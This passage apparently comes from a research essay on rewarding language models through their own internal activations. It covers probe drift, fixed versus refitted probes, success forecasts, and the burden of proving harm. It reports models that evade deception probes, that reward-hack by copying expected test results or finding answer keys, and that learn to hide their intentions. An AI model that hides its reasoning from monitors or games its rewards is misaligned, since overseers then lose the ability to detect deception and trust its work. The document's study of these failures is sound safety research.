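It also raises the question of which checks count as similar. Nanda argues that "model internals" covers many tools, which need not fail together. When training defeats a linear probe, other tools may still work, such as a non-linear probe, a probe for another concept, or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about another model's activations). Wong and colleagues found that the drift was strongest near the layer their probe read, which supports Nanda's argument. But three language model judges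 that they kept out of training lost nearly as much accuracy as the judge that set the penalty.

A held-out probe at a distant layer may therefore escape the drift but still give wrong readings on new kinds of text. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's post expected reinforcement learning to be worse than passing gradients through the probe, because the model would learn to keep its thinking from triggering the detector and that habit would carry over to other probes. Nanda was less concerned about reinforcement learning because no gradient passes through the probe, but considered the question open.

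Probes can also become less accurate when training doesn't use internal signals. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming tasks where the best strategy was to copy the expected test result into the code. Even with no probe in the reward, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to that task still detected the copying perfectly.

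Kokotajlo's condition is easier to meet for success forecasts than for deception detectors, because developers can often measure success directly. They can keep some tests out of training and compare the agent's pass rate on them with its forecasts. That would show whether the forecasts were inflated, but not whether the agent's reports were still honest or whether an honesty probe still worked.

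Participants in the same discussion also pointed out that developers have long used something like this reward. Many reward models trained on human preferences end in a linear head, which computes a score from the last layer's activations with the same formula as a linear probe. One comment concluded that this had not done anything very bad to interpretability. The precedent supports only part of that conclusion, because the activations normally belong to a separate reward model, which the policy's training doesn't change. Such reward models are therefore a precedent for the frozen copy, and PPO's value heads are a precedent for the baseline, but neither is a precedent for rewarding a model according to its own current activations.

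### Keeping the probe fixed or refitting it

Nanda worries more about probes that developers regularly refit, for example every 100 updates, than about fixed ones. A fixed linear probe measures a single direction in the activations. Once a model moves the information out of that direction, it gains nothing more by hiding it further, and a new probe will probably find it elsewhere. If developers keep refitting the probe, moving the information increases reward only until the next refit. Eventually, hiding the information increases reward only if no linear probe can detect it. Nanda acknowledges that refitting probably also makes the method more effective, since honest improvement becomes the more reliable way to earn reward.

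One commenter found a gap in this argument. Training could leave the representation where it was, move it somewhere a refitted probe can find it, or move it somewhere a refitted probe can't. If the representation has moved once and a refitted probe found it, that is a reason to expect it to move again, but not to expect the next refitted probe to fail. Nanda replied that refitting the probe and training further puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually break it.

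The evidence so far is slightly against Nanda's prediction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested training with constantly refitted probes, which put stronger pressure on the activations than a reward would. New linear probes still worked on labelled examples afterwards, though longer training might have changed that result.

Success forecasts complicate the choice because a fixed probe goes out of date as the agent improves, so developers have a reason to refit it even if the agent isn't evading it. They can refit it freely when it serves as a baseline, as POISE does at every update. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the agent, they can refit it to new runs without changing the copy, which makes Nanda's argument much weaker. The argument becomes somewhat stronger again if developers replace the frozen copy with recent versions of the agent, as Yeung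 and Ramaswamy did in Countdown. The dispute matters most when a refitted probe reads and rewards the copy being trained, and nobody has tested that design with success forecasts over long runs.

### Whether capability training is safer

Nanda guesses that using internal signals purely to improve capabilities would do much less damage to later checks than using them to make a model safe. Capability uses include training a model to write code without needless error handling, or to adapt to a user's language and culture. Such training gives the model no particular reason to disguise deception. Nanda counts preventing reward hacking as both a safety and a capability goal, and thinks that using internal signals for it might make deception in general harder to detect.

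Even when training on a model's internals does less damage to later checks, it may still not work. Yeung and Ramaswamy used their correctness probe to train a model on arithmetic, a pure capability, and performance collapsed. Yet training on outcomes alone had made the same kind of signal clearer, raising the probe's AUROC from 0.912 to 0.982.

Success forecasts bear on safety as well as capability, in two ways. First, local credit could train away the agent's doubt about its own work. Second, a probe fitted to test results learns to predict that the tests will pass, whether the agent repairs the program or cheats. In Goodfire's study of three leading open models on three agent benchmarks, between 50% and 96% of runs contained reward hacking. The definition was broad and included reasoning about hidden tests, so cheating may explain the success of far fewer runs. But if an agent finds the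 answer key at step 12, an accurate forecast should rise there, and local credit would reward that step specifically. Ordinary outcome training would spread the same credit over the whole run.

A frozen copy doesn't solve this problem, since the text may show that the agent has found the key. A baseline doesn't add to the problem, but the outcome reward still favours cheating. Nobody has tested whether rewarding a success forecast makes cheating more common, or harder for a separate probe to detect.

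*Don’t you mean “the most conditionally forbidden technique?”* proposes the stricter condition that developers may train on internals only if no capability training follows. A success forecast used as a reward could hardly meet this condition, because its purpose is to guide capability training.

### Who has to show harm

A critic of Nanda's post argued that AI companies misplace the burden of proof by assuming that a useful training method leaves their checks intact until someone shows that it doesn't. The critic's example was training on written reasoning, which Anthropic had done before OpenAI published evidence that such training can teach models to hide their intentions.

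Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for hidden representations, even if the company selling a method never did. But critics would have to show that the method fails at its purpose or breaks an important tool, not just that it changes representations. Written reasoning was an easy case because anyone can read it and it is clearly useful. Anthropic's production monitors now make it easier to argue that internal tools are important too.

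Part of this disagreement comes from treating research and deployment as one question. Nanda defends research, most of which uses small models that nobody will rely on, and it would be odd to demand proof of safety before an experiment meant to measure it. The critic is worried about deployment, where the company should have to run the test because it is often the only one with access to the model's activations.

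Goodfire became the focus of the dispute because critics believed it planned to sell leading AI companies help with training on internals. Nanda doubted this because an outside firm can't adapt the method to a company's own training software and models, there are only about five such customers, and Nanda expected none to pay more than about $25 million for the ideas. A critic answered that Goodfire's investors must expect more than $1.2 billion in profits from somewhere. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. The talks are evidence of commercial interest in the research, but not of a plan to train on internals.

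Nanda also expected the engineering to delay adoption, since changing a company's training software is risky and expensive. Another participant estimated that a probe-based reward would take a few days' work, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". The lower estimate seems more plausible for success forecasts, because POISE takes its activations from a pass the training software already makes. A large gain in performance would therefore probably be enough to persuade a company.

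The evidence the company should have to provide depends on the design. If the forecasts serve as a baseline, it could inspect the code to confirm that no action influences its own baseline, then compare how well its monitors work on this agent and on one trained on outcomes alone. If the forecasts come from a frozen copy of the model, it would also need to check that high forecasts still correlate with success on the agent's newest runs. Reading the reward from the copy being trained requires the most evidence, including measurements of drift and tests of honesty probes kept out of training, repeated throughout training.
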